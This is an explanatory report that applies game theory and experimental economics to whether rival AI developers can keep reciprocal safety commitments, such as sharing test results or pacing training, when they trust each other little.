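# Reciprocal safety commitments among AI developers under low mutual trust

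## What a reciprocal commitment asks of rivals, and where trust enters

A reciprocal safety commitment is a promise by rival developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to give something up for safety, on the understanding that the others will do the same. The rivals are mainly the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete for customers, researchers and computing power, and most of their safety promises are voluntary. A company that keeps its promise may therefore be the only one that slows down.

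There is some reason to think these companies trust each other little. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios news article, concluded that AI's builders trust neither themselves nor each other to control the technology in an unregulated race. This is a journalist's interpretation rather than a measurement, but it fits what executives were asking for. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote the same week that only a legal mandate could ensure that every company complied.

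Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a way to work out how much trust a promise needs and when trust is irrelevant.

### What rivals can promise, and what it costs them

Developers can agree to run safety tests on each other's models and exchange the results. They can warn each other of dangerous capabilities, or give an outside assessor ongoing access to their offices and systems. They can also delay training or releasing a model. OpenAI went further in 2018, when it promised to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious rival that came close to artificial general intelligence.

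Testing and sharing take staff time and may show a competitor where a model is weak, but delay is a larger sacrifice. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), then researchers at OpenAI, list the possible loss of a first-mover advantage as one of the main costs of careful development. The first company to market can lock in customers and secure scarce hardware, data and talent before its rivals do. Careful development also requires spending on testing and research, can make a product perform worse (a self-driving car with a speed limit, for example), and sometimes means giving up a lucrative product.

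Askell and colleagues concede that first-mover advantages do not always exist. A late entrant can copy the leader's research and wait until the market and the regulations are clearer. They present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first gives at least a moderate advantage.

Companies have recently reported some of these sacrifices. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model, the long and expensive first stage of training, by at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and related teams, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said its own pause in September had hurt it competitively. These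 are the companies' own accounts. When Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, the blogger Zvi replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

Rivals that make a reciprocal commitment can still compete for customers. Askell and colleagues say a company *cooperates* if it keeps its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level and *defects* if it lets that investment fall below that level.

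### The payoff table and the trust threshold

Suppose that two developers have promised to send each other the results of their safety tests, including the embarrassing ones. Each must decide whether to send full results before it knows what the other has done. Askell and colleagues represent choices of this kind with a table of payoffs, where a higher number means an outcome that the developer likes better. From the point of view of one developer, with numbers invented for the example, the table looks like this:

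| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Developer cooperates | a = 6 | b = 1 |
| Developer defects | c = 5 | d = 3 |

If both share their results, both fix faults sooner and the developer gets 6. If it shares and the rival does not, it gives away useful information, receives none in return, and gets 1. If it withholds its results while the rival shares, it gets 5, and if neither shares, it gets 3. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection (a above d) because, in a race, when every company cuts back on safety, each ends up in about the position it would have held anyway, but with a riskier product.

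Trust enters as p, the probability that the developer assigns to its rival cooperating. Askell and colleagues note that trust has other definitions. The political scientist Andrew Kydd, quoted in E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?*, defines it as the belief that the other side is willing to reciprocate cooperation. Kydd's definition differs from p because a rival that is willing to cooperate may still hold back out of fear.

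Five things then make cooperation more attractive:

- High trust: p is larger.
- Shared upside: mutual cooperation is worth more, so a is larger.
- Low exposure: cooperating alone hurts less, so b is larger.
- Low advantage: defecting on a cooperator brings less, so c is smaller.
- Shared downside: mutual defection is worse, so d is smaller.

Cooperating pays better than defecting when its expected payoff is higher:

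p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Collecting the terms gives p × (a − c) > (1 − p) × (d − b). The left side is what the developer gains by cooperating if the rival cooperates too, weighted by how likely that is. The right side is what it loses by cooperating if the rival defects, weighted in the same way. Provided that a exceeds c and d exceeds b, solving for p gives the trust threshold:

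p > (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b))

In the example, the threshold is 2 / (1 + 2), or two thirds. A developer does better to share its results if it thinks its rival is 70 per cent likely to share, but not if it thinks the chance is 60 per cent. The rival has its own threshold, which may be different if its payoffs are, and the exchange happens only if each developer's estimate of the other is above its own threshold.

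If the developers agree to leave out details that a competitor could use commercially, sharing alone does less harm to the developer that shares, and b rises from 1 to 2. The threshold then falls to 1 / (1 + 1), or one half. A one-point change in cooperation's favour in any of the other three payoffs would have the same effect, but larger changes have unequal effects. If b rises to 3, cooperating alone is no worse than mutual defection, so the threshold drops to zero and the slightest chance of reciprocation is enough. Raising a, the value of mutual cooperation, never brings the threshold to zero; even with a at 20, it is still about 12 per cent. Reducing the loss from unreciprocated cooperation can therefore make cooperation worthwhile for rivals with too little trust to be persuaded by a larger shared benefit.

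### Doubt about the rival and the temptation to exploit it

This derivation depends heavily on the condition that a exceeds c. Suppose b returns to 1 and c rises from 5 to 7, perhaps because a rival's test results now let a developer win a large contract. Against a rival that is certain to cooperate, cooperating then yields 6 and defecting yields 7. Against a rival that is certain to defect, cooperating yields 1 and defecting yields 3. The inequality reduces to p > 2, which no probability can satisfy.

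Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The original table, with c at 5, is an *assurance game*, in which each player's best reply is to match the other's choice. It is also known as the stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's example of two hunters who can bring down a stag together or catch a less valuable hare alone.

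In the assurance game, the obstacle to cooperation is doubt. A developer wants to share its results but holds them back because it fears that its rival will not share, and good evidence that the rival will share would change its mind. In the prisoner's dilemma, the obstacle is *exploitation*, which means gaining from a rival's kept promise while not keeping one's own. Evidence that the rival is reliable does not help here, since a defector gains more the more reliably the rival cooperates. The payoffs have to change. Fines, legal liability and customers who refuse unsafe products all lower c. The prospect of dealing with the same rival again can also lower it, because retaliation reduces the gain from cheating. Askell and colleagues note that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may come to resemble a stag hunt.

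An outside observer sees a broken promise in either case. A developer that defects out of doubt may even find afterwards that its rival cooperated. It then gets 5 at the rival's expense, though it would have preferred the 6 from mutual cooperation.

The press has tended to describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, the more pessimistic of the two games, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). As the table shows, that label is right only if a company would still rather race when it is sure that its rivals have slowed down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a choice between slowing down at the risk of falling behind and pressing ahead at the risk of losing control. These are the risks of cooperating alone (b) and of mutual defection (d), and an assurance game has both.

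*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that. It describes the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then argues that racing is not in the racer's own interest, because it raises the risk of catastrophe, promises less than its advocates think and makes opponents more likely to race. Which game the companies are in may also depend on what they promise. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios built on game theory, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. On that classification, the same two companies might only need to overcome doubt about each other to exchange test results, but be tempted to break a promise about the speed of training. However, the scenarios are invented, and companies do not publish their payoffs.

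In a formal model from September 2026, the answer depends on how dangerous the technology is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximizing firms that continuously choose how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds safety, both firms face a risk of disaster that rises with the gap. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

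When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium (a pattern from which neither firm gains by departing alone), but lasting joint restraint is not. At middling risk, both racing and "pacing", in which the firms hold back to let safety catch up, are equilibria, much as in the assurance game. At high risk, only pacing is. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, so their restraint does not come from goodwill. Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its progress for a time can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more profitable. Openness between developers can therefore reduce the temptation to cheat as well as doubt about what a rival is doing.

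### Why trust and distrust feed on themselves

Trust and payoffs also affect each other. If a developer learns that its rival now stands to gain more from cooperation, it has more reason to expect cooperation, so p rises even if nothing else has changed. If the developer then shows that it trusts the rival more, the rival can infer that the developer is more likely to cooperate and should trust it more in return. Askell and colleagues point out that falling trust can reinforce itself just as easily. They add that more trust can instead weaken the incentive to cooperate in games where the best reply to cooperation is defection.

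A single doubter can start the downward cycle. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, analyse an assurance game in which each player is either "normal", with the payoffs of that game, or "bad", meaning it always defects. Trust here, as in Kydd, is a belief about the other player's type. With the payoffs of the test-sharing example, a normal player has reason to cooperate only if it puts the chance of a bad rival at one third or less, which is equivalent to the two-thirds threshold.

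Suppose everyone knows that the first developer is normal, but the first developer thinks there is a one-half chance that its rival is bad. The first developer will defect. The rival knows this, so it defects too, even though it knows the first developer is normal. A developer's second-order trust, meaning its belief about how far the other trusts it, can therefore undo a commitment that its own opinion of the other would have supported. Even when mistrust is low on both sides, mutual defection remains an equilibrium alongside mutual cooperation, so cooperation also requires each developer to expect the other to act on its good intentions.

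Mistakes about what a rival has done make cooperation harder. Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its rival is normal, a normal rival would keep its promise, and observers mistake a kept promise for a broken one 10 per cent of the time. Out of every 100 such rivals, 20 are bad and break the promise, and 8 are normal and keep it but appear to have broken it. Only 8 of the 28 rivals that appear to have broken the promise are therefore normal, so one apparent breach cuts the developer's trust from 80 per cent to about 29 per cent, far below what cooperation requires. In a repeated version of the game with short-sighted players, Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that two normal players eventually learn to cooperate if both can see how each action was perceived. If each side's perceptions stay private, they can fall into permanent conflict.

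Distrust also lasts because people rarely find out when it was mistaken. In work by the psychologist Detlef Fetchenhauer and colleagues, summarized by Psychologie Aktuell, people who trusted the wrong person discovered their mistake, but people who refused to trust a reliable person usually did not. When the researchers told participants how every partner would have behaved, including those they had not trusted, participants stopped underestimating others. A developer that never sends its results similarly does not learn what its rival would have sent back.

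Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the two-by-two table leaves a lot out. Cooperation comes in degrees. Anthropic's six-week delay, for example, did not stop its smaller-scale research, so a rival asked to match it would first have to decide what Anthropic had given up. Companies may also defect unintentionally, by failing to foresee the consequences of a small safety budget. And it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement, which leaves rivals with no clear threshold for responding. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related complaint about the pauses of summer 2026. Companies had so far made ad hoc decisions to slow down, and he told Fortune (2026) that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

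Askell and colleagues also simplify in two ways that make the picture more pessimistic than necessary. They treat a repeated relationship as a single encounter, and they assume companies are driven only by profit. They do not find the second assumption plausible, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

### Three ways of falling short

People who study cooperation often say that it falls short of what rational models predict when trust starts low. Whether this is true depends on which of three benchmarks is used: the best joint outcome (both developers share and each gets 6), the best reply to what partners actually do, or the best reply to a player's own beliefs, right or wrong.

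An experiment shows how much people can underestimate strangers' trustworthiness. Participants watched videos of other people and judged who would share their winnings. They expected 52 per cent to share, but 80 per cent did, according to PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap*. Strangers are not companies and the experiment used a different game, but the two figures fall on either side of the two-thirds threshold in the test-sharing example.

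A developer that thinks its rival is 52 per cent likely to cooperate expects a payoff of about 4.0 from defecting and 3.6 from cooperating, so it defects, which is the right choice given its beliefs. If rivals in fact cooperate 80 per cent of the time, it averages 4.6 when it could have averaged 5.0 by cooperating. It gets less because it misjudged its rivals, and it falls even further short of the 6 that each would have received if both had cooperated.

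This is a problem for the common claim. In a single encounter, a rational player does not cooperate if its trust is below the threshold, and in a prisoner's dilemma it does not cooperate at any level of trust. When the model predicts no cooperation, actual cooperation cannot be lower than predicted. To find players who cooperate less than their beliefs warrant, an experimenter has to measure those beliefs and look for players who defect even though their trust is above the threshold. An example would be a developer that put its rival's reliability at 80 per cent and still withheld its results, since doubt about the rival could not explain that decision.

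## One-off experiments: doubt about a partner and fear of betrayal

People who play a game once with an anonymous stranger have no reputation to protect and no chance to retaliate, so one-off experiments can separate trust from the effects of repeated dealings. They can also test whether people cooperate less than their expectations of their partners, or their partners' actual behaviour, would justify.

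### An assurance game with trust labels

Jansson and Eriksson (2015), in *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game*, studied doubt on its own. In their first experiment, 234 students at Stockholm University played an assurance game with a series of anonymous partners, and one randomly drawn game determined what each student earned. If both players cooperated, each got 150 Swedish kronor. A player who cooperated alone got nothing, and a player who defected got 100 whatever the partner did. A defector gained nothing from the partner's cooperation, so neither player could exploit the other. The threshold formula gives 100 / (50 + 100), or two thirds, the same as in the test-sharing example.

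Before playing, the students said how far they agreed with statements such as "Most people are basically honest". Jansson and Eriksson labeled roughly the upper half of each session "high truster" and the lower half "low truster". They then told players some of these labels and varied who knew what. The instructions called the two choices A and B, and nobody learned any results until the end of the session.

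Players who knew whether their partner was labelled a high or low truster cooperated 58 per cent of the time with high trusters and 31 per cent of the time with low trusters. Low trusters also preferred to cooperate with high trusters, so players were not simply favouring their own kind. Jansson and Eriksson attribute the gap to second-order trust. The label describes how much a partner trusts others, not how reliable the partner is, but a partner who trusts people probably expects cooperation and is therefore more likely to cooperate.

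*Third-order trust* is a player's belief about how far the partner feels trusted. If a player learns that the partner knows them as a low truster, they can expect the partner to anticipate distrust and hold back, so they should hold back too, however trusting they are. When a player's label was common knowledge, high trusters cooperated 52 per cent of the time and low trusters 31 per cent. When players had no reason to think that the partner knew their label, the figures were 49 and 43 per cent. A player's own disposition to trust seems to have mattered much less than the partner's knowledge of it.

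High and low trusters might still have differed in some other way. Jansson and Eriksson therefore ran another experiment, with 104 students, in which they assigned the labels at random and told everyone so. Each student played under both labels. Players still cooperated 67 per cent of the time with "high trusters" and 27 per cent with "low trusters". A student's own label had a similar effect if the partner knew it, with students cooperating 59 per cent of the time as "high trusters" and 25 per cent as "low trusters".

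A shared belief can evidently change what people do even when everyone knows it has no basis, because each player expects the other to act on it. Jansson and Eriksson conclude that institutions could increase cooperation just by influencing what people believe about each other. However, they did not test labels unrelated to trust, so another word that pointed to one of the two choices might have worked as well.

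### Whether the students cooperated too little

Cooperation in these games was well below the best joint outcome, in which everybody cooperates and gets 150 kronor. Whether a player who defected made a mistake is a different question, and the answer depends on how often partners cooperated. The easiest cases to check are pairs from the first experiment in which both players had the same label and the same information:

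| Pair | What each player knew | Share who cooperated | Average earned by cooperating | Earned by defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two high trusters | Both labels | 61% | 91.5 | 100 |
| Two high trusters | Partner's label only | 68% | 102 | 100 |
| Two low trusters | Both labels | 22% | 33 | 100 |
| Two low trusters | Partner's label only | 35% | 52.5 | 100 |

When two high trusters knew both labels, 61 per cent of them cooperated. Cooperating with such a partner therefore earned an average of 0.61 × 150, or 91.5 kronor, while defecting earned a guaranteed 100. Cooperating earned more than defecting only when high trusters knew their partner's label but not their own. In that case 68 per cent cooperated, and the gain was about 2 kronor. This part of the experiment had 59 high trusters, so the difference between 61 and 68 per cent comes down to four people. The true rate in both cases could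 easily be two thirds, at which cooperating and defecting earn the same. Low trusters were clearly much better off defecting against each other.

These students therefore cooperated no less than was rational given what their partners did. Signs of low trust moved them towards mutual defection, the worse of the game's two equilibria. Jansson and Eriksson did not ask players how likely they thought their partner was to cooperate, so the experiment does not show whether each player acted on their own beliefs.

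### Relying on a person and relying on a lottery

In a *trust game*, one player, the truster, moves first, and the partner can then exploit that move. *Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) used a simple version. The truster could either take a sure $10, which also gave the partner $10, or rely on the partner, who then chose between $15 for each of them and a split that gave the partner $22 and the truster $8. A developer that sends its test results first and waits for its rival's is in a position similar to the truster's. Relying on the partner pays at least $10 on average if the chance that the partner is trustworthy is at least (10 − 8) / (15 − 8), or about 29 per cent.

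Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked trusters how large the share of trustworthy partners would have to be before they would rely on one, rather than asking for a yes or a no. If the actual share in the room was at least that large, the partner's choice determined the payoffs. If it was smaller, the truster got a sure $10. Trusters had no reason to misstate their figure, because it could not change the actual share.

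For other participants, a draw from an urn replaced the partner's decision, with the same amounts of money at stake. In one version, the draw also determined the earnings of a second person, who had no choice to make. Participants required a 54 per cent chance of a good outcome when it depended on a person, 32 per cent when it depended on a draw that also paid somebody else, and 37 per cent when the draw affected only themselves. People who cared only about money and odds would have required the same chance in every version.

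Bohnet and Zeckhauser infer that being cheated hurts people beyond the lost money, and they call the reluctance to risk it *betrayal aversion*. For a truster who values each dollar equally, a demand for 54 per cent makes sense if getting $8 after a betrayal feels like getting about $4.

In this experiment, the trusters' caution cost them almost nothing. Nine of the 31 partners (29 per cent) were trustworthy, so relying on a partner earned $10.03 on average. If 45 per cent had been trustworthy, relying on a partner would have earned $11.15 on average, but more than half of the trusters would probably still have refused, since the median demand was 50 per cent.

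Fear of betrayal can make people cooperate less than their beliefs warrant. A truster who correctly puts a partner's reliability at 45 per cent and still refuses gives up money, and so cooperates too little if the model counts only dollars. But the refusal is not clearly irrational. If betrayal hurts, the hurt belongs in the payoff table, where it lowers b, the value of cooperating alone, and raises the threshold.

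Bohnet and Zeckhauser admit that their data fit other explanations. People may dislike giving up control, or find it unpleasant to judge a stranger's character. To support their own explanation, they cite experiments in which employers spent money to punish workers who had accepted a generous wage and then shirked. A person who merely disliked giving up control would have no reason to do that.

### Trusting more than expectations justify

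*Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, describes two studies in which a participant could keep $5 or pass it to a stranger, for whom it became $20. The stranger could then return $10 or keep everything. Both studies recorded how reliable each participant thought the stranger was.

On average, participants put the chance of getting money back at 45 per cent in one study and 59 per cent in the other. The lowest chance of winning at which they would bet $5 on a lottery that paid $10 averaged 62 and 75 per cent. In each study, only 30 per cent of participants thought the stranger was at least as reliable as the lottery they would have accepted. By their own standards, only those participants should have passed the money on, but 64 per cent did so in one study and 56 per cent in the other.

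This comparison goes against the common claim about low trust. Many people with low expectations cooperated even though their expectations did not justify it. Yet participants cooperated too little given how strangers actually behaved. In the two studies, 79 and 90 per cent of strangers returned money, so passing on the $5 brought back $7.90 or $9.00 on average.

Dunning and colleagues think the extra trust comes from something like good manners. People feel uncomfortable keeping the $5 because it implies that the stranger is dishonest. In a further study, some of the strangers had to toss a coin instead of making a decision, so refusing to pass the money on implied nothing about their character. Trust fell from 67 to 44 per cent, even though the coin gave participants slightly better odds. In other work by the group, 41 per cent of those who trusted said that they did not want to or were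 ambivalent about it, which counts against the explanation that people trust because they enjoy being generous.

This is hard to reconcile with Bohnet and Zeckhauser, whose participants were more willing to rely on chance than on a person. Dunning and colleagues also report that how betrayed people expected to feel did not predict whether they trusted. The way the researchers put the question may explain part of the conflict. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's trusters named a percentage for a whole room, which insulted nobody, whereas participants in the $5 game had to accept or refuse a particular person. The partners also behaved very differently. Only 29 per cent were trustworthy in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game, where cheating gained them $7, compared with 79 and 90 per cent in the $5 game, where it gained them $10. Since trustworthiness varied so much among students in similar games, no single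 figure for how far people can be trusted will apply to other settings.

Politeness may also matter less when people see themselves as competitors. Dunning and colleagues gave students a trust game and, before or after it, a game with the same payoffs in which both players chose at the same time. They call the simultaneous game a prisoner's dilemma, but note that it isn't strictly one, because a player who expects cooperation does better by cooperating. In two studies, 63 and 56 per cent of students trusted their partner in the trust game, but only 31 and 36 per cent cooperated in the simultaneous game. Students expected somewhat less of their partners in the simultaneous game, but the difference was too small to explain the gap.

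When asked what the two games resembled, people compared the trust game to doing a favour or helping a colleague, and the simultaneous game to chess, poker and roulette. The students also cooperated in the simultaneous game roughly as much as their expectations and attitude to risk would justify, with no extra trust. Companies that see themselves as being in a race are probably in a situation closer to the simultaneous game than to the trust game.

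### Sharing a common fund with people who trust little

Safety commitments often involve more than two developers, and each may be tempted to leave the burden to the others. In *Trust, Beliefs and Cooperation*, Kim, Putterman and Zhang tested how people behave in a group with this temptation when they know the other members are distrustful.

The 120 participants, all Brown University students, first played a trust game in both roles. The researchers ranked the 20 students in each session on trust, measured by how much they had sent to a partner, and on trustworthiness, measured by how much they had returned. The students then played a five-person prisoner's dilemma. Each received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a fund shared with four others. Each member received 0.4 tokens for every token in the fund, so if everybody contributed everything, each ended up with 40 tokens instead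 of 20. But a contributor lost 0.6 of a token on each one contributed, so a member earned most by contributing nothing, whatever the others did.

Students made this decision for five possible groups, one of which then determined their payment. They knew only how the other four members ranked on average. They contributed 8.6 tokens with a randomly formed group, 11.5 when the others ranked high for trust, and 4.9 when the others ranked low. Rankings for trustworthiness had almost the same effect, with contributions of 11.2 and 4.6. The low figures show how students in general acted when they expected distrustful or unreliable group members, rather than how distrustful students acted.

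Information about low trust cut contributions by 43 per cent compared with a random group, to a quarter of what would have been best for everyone. This was still more than the standard model of selfish players predicts, which is a contribution of zero.

Trust mattered because most of the students preferred to contribute when they thought that others would. Kim and colleagues note that the economist Amartya Sen described in 1967 how people who prefer to return cooperation can be playing an assurance game even when the money payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, because they care about more than the money. The same could be true of developers, but only if those who run them would rather keep a promise that a rival is also keeping than profit from breaking it.

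Kim and colleagues also asked students how much they expected the others to contribute, and what they thought the others expected. Students who expected one more token from the others contributed about one more token themselves. Once the researchers accounted for these expectations, beliefs about what the others expected made no further difference. This result may be compatible with the importance of second-order trust in Jansson and Eriksson's experiments, despite the apparent conflict. Learning that a partner is trusting can change what a player expects the partner to do, and that expectation may then drive the player's choice. Jansson and Eriksson did not measure this expectation.

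Students who had returned little in the trust game also tended to underestimate what others would contribute, while those who had returned a lot tended to overestimate it. Kim and colleagues had predicted this, on the theory that people judge strangers partly by themselves. For the same reason, a developer that would break its own promise may be too quick to assume that its rival would do the same.

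### Promises that nobody can enforce

If cooperation depends on expectations, even an unenforceable promise might increase it. The standard model predicts no effect, because a selfish player loses nothing by lying and a partner who understands this will ignore the promise.

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) let one of the two players in a trust game send a single message. According to Ben-Ner, Putterman and Ren, in *Lavish Returns on Cheap Talk*, both trust and trustworthiness rose when the message came from the player who would later have the chance to cheat, but a message from the truster affected neither. Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation is that someone who makes a promise raises the partner's expectations and would feel guilty about disappointing them. Jansson and Eriksson mention a later study that suggests a simpler motive, a preference for keeping one's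 word. The common fund results also give little support to the guilt explanation, since beliefs about what others expected had no separate effect there, although nobody in that game had promised anything.

Ben-Ner and colleagues let both players communicate. Their 264 participants, all University of Minnesota students, played ten rounds, each with a new anonymous partner. The truster had ten experimental dollars, worth 10 cents each, and could send any number of them. The partner received three times that amount and decided what fraction to return. In some rounds, the players first exchanged proposals by clicking on a table of numbers. In others, they could also chat by text for one minute beforehand. No agreement was binding.

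The players could maximise their combined payoff and split it equally if the truster sent all ten and the partner returned 20 of the resulting 30, which left each with 20. They did this in 33 per cent of rounds without communication, 34 per cent with numerical proposals only, and 68 per cent with chat.

Chat also made people more likely to keep the deal. After agreeing to it, trusters sent the full amount 94 per cent of the time if they had exchanged only numbers and 99 per cent if they had also chatted. Their partners then returned the agreed amount 67 per cent of the time after numbers alone and 85 per cent after chat. Even if a cheating partner returns nothing, a truster who risks ten to get back 20 needs the partner to keep the deal only half the time. Partners exceeded that rate both with and without chat, although the agreements were unenforceable.

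Part of the difference came from putting the terms into words. Among players who had chatted, partners broke 13 per cent of the deals they had first agreed in words and 22 per cent of those agreed only in numbers. Explicit assurances such as "you have my word" were associated with slightly larger returns, but the evidence for this is weak.

In the first five rounds, trusters who had exchanged numerical proposals without reaching agreement sent less than trusters who could not communicate. Ben-Ner and colleagues infer that the failed exchange reduced the trusters' confidence. Pairs that failed to agree may also have included more people who were suspicious to begin with.

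### What carries over from students to companies

The participants in these experiments were students playing for small sums, not executives or companies. In the Minnesota experiment, a partner who broke the fair deal gained $2. Ben-Ner and colleagues suggest low stakes as one possible reason their students were more trusting and trustworthy than students in an earlier experiment at the same university. A developer that breaks a promise to delay a model might gain a large market share, so how often students kept their word is a poor guide to what a developer would do.

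Companies also make decisions in groups. Dunning and colleagues cite an experiment by Kugler and colleagues (2007) in which people who discussed the decision in a group trusted less than people who decided alone. If individuals trust strangers partly to avoid insulting them, a board or management team may feel less of that pressure, particularly towards a competitor. Betrayal aversion might be weaker if the company treats a broken promise as an ordinary business loss, but it could be stronger if an executive who argued for trusting the rival would suffer personally.

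Other differences favour cooperation among the companies. Laboratory partners were anonymous and met once, while the leading developers know each other, expect to deal with each other again and have public reputations to lose.

The argument about second-order trust should apply to companies better than the evidence on manners and guilt does, because it doesn't depend on feelings. It requires only a developer that would cooperate if its rival did and that has to guess what the rival expects. The Stockholm percentages don't show how often such a developer would hold back.

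The findings on promises are harder to apply to AI developers, for a practical reason as well as a psychological one. Students who agreed on the fair deal knew to the cent what each of them had to do, and saw at the end of the round whether their partner had done it. If a developer promises to share important safety findings, its rival has to work out which findings were important and whether any are missing.

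## Repeated dealings: how much trust a start needs, and what a small first step adds

The leading AI developers deal with each other repeatedly. A company that withholds its test results in the spring may want its rival's results in the autumn, and the rival will remember. Repetition also lets each side start with a small commitment and see how the other responds before risking more.

### How repetition changes the game

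In an example prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

Now suppose that after every round there is a fixed chance, written δ, that the same two players meet again. They can expect 1 / (1 − δ) rounds in total, which is 2.5 rounds if δ is 0.6. Each player chooses between two plans. One is to defect always. The other, which game theorists call *grim trigger*, is to cooperate until the other player defects, and then to defect for good. With δ at 0.6, the expected totals are:

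- Two grim-trigger players cooperate throughout, and each gets 3 × 2.5, so a = 7.5.
- A grim-trigger player who meets a defector gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the 1.5 further rounds expected, so b = 1.5.
- A defector who meets a grim-trigger player gets 5 and then 1 a round, so c = 5 + 1.5 = 6.5.
- Two defectors get 1 a round, so d = 2.5.

Mutual cooperation is now worth more than exploitation (a exceeds c), which makes the repeated game an assurance game between the two plans. The threshold formula gives (2.5 − 1.5) / ((7.5 − 6.5) + (2.5 − 1.5)), or one half. The same steps give the other rows of this table:

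| Chance of another round (δ) | a | b | c | d | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 0.67 | 5.67 | 1.67 | None: defecting always pays more |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 12 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 30 | 9 | 14 | 10 | 6% |

A player who cheats a cooperator gains 2 extra points once but loses 2 points in every later round, so cheating is worthwhile when the players expect less than one further round (δ below 0.5). As δ rises above 0.5, the trust threshold falls steeply because a longer relationship adds to the gain from cooperation but not to the risk. A grim-trigger player who meets a defector loses 1 point in the first round and nothing after that, however long the game lasts.

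Trust in this calculation is the probability that the other player follows grim trigger. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium whatever δ is, as in the one-off assurance game. Impatience raises the trust needed. If a developer puts the chance of another round at 0.75 but values the next round's results only 80 per cent as much as this round's, its effective δ is 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6, and its threshold rises from 20 to 50 per cent.

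### How often people cooperate when the game repeats

Experimenters imitate an open-ended relationship by using a random draw after each round to decide whether a pair continues. When a game ends, everyone starts another with a new partner. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers that used this method or, for comparison, single-round games. The data cover 2,415 subjects and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. Dal Bó, Fréchette or both co-wrote 40 per cent of the papers, but they report that the main results also hold in other people's data.

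They compare games by whether any equilibrium supports cooperation, and by whether the trust threshold (to which they give a more technical name) is above one half. The table shows the percentage of subjects who cooperated in the first round of their first, seventh and fifteenth games:

| Type of game | 1st game | 7th game | 15th game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No equilibrium supports cooperation | 34 | 14 | 17 |
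| An equilibrium supports cooperation | 51 | 49 | 53 |
| Threshold above one half, or no threshold | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| Threshold of one half or less | 54 | 56 | 63 |

Beginners respond only weakly to the incentives. As they gain experience, cooperation rates differ more between games with different incentives, mainly because people stop cooperating where they cannot benefit from it. Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had found the same decline in their own experiment, and concluded that cooperation lasts as players gain experience only if it is a possible equilibrium.

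People often fail to cooperate even when cooperation is a possible equilibrium. Where the threshold was above one half, they cooperated about as rarely as in one-off games. In one experiment with a threshold of 80 per cent, at most one of the 20 subjects started the seventh game by cooperating, whereas 86 per cent did so in another with a threshold of 5 per cent. But the threshold is only loosely related to how many people cooperate. In a third experiment, with a threshold of 35 per cent, only about a third of the 20 subjects cooperated.

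Cooperation rates diverge between groups as people gain experience. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 lifts cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in the first game, but from 20 to 81 per cent in the fifteenth. What people learn depends partly on luck. A subject whose last partner had opened with cooperation was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next one, and a subject whose last game had run for 15 rounds rather than five was 6 points more likely to. A few early encounters could therefore lead a group whose trust begins near the threshold into lasting cooperation or lasting defection.

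The theory allows both cooperation and defection in these games, so a cooperation rate of about one half is consistent with it. The games most favourable to cooperation are more informative. At δ = 0.895 in the estimate above, the threshold is only about 6 per cent, and roughly four in five players open with cooperation. The fifth who open with defection give up a good deal of money, because their partners cooperate far more often than the threshold requires. Dal Bó and Fréchette leave open why these players do not see how profitable a cooperative start would be.

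Feelings seem to matter less in repeated games than in one-off games. Where an equilibrium supported cooperation, neither generosity in a giving game nor behaviour in a trust game predicted who cooperated. In one of the surveyed studies, most subjects said their main aim was to earn the most points in the long run. In another, players who knew a round was the last rarely cooperated, even when they knew their partner was cooperating. A profit-seeking company could likewise cooperate to earn more in the long run.

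Repetition also supports cooperation best when partners stay together. In an experiment by Duffy and Ochs (2009), participants in groups of six or 14 changed partners anonymously after each round. Cooperation soon settled near the level of one-off games, even though the chance of another round was 0.9. The leading AI developers know each other, so they are closer to fixed pairs.

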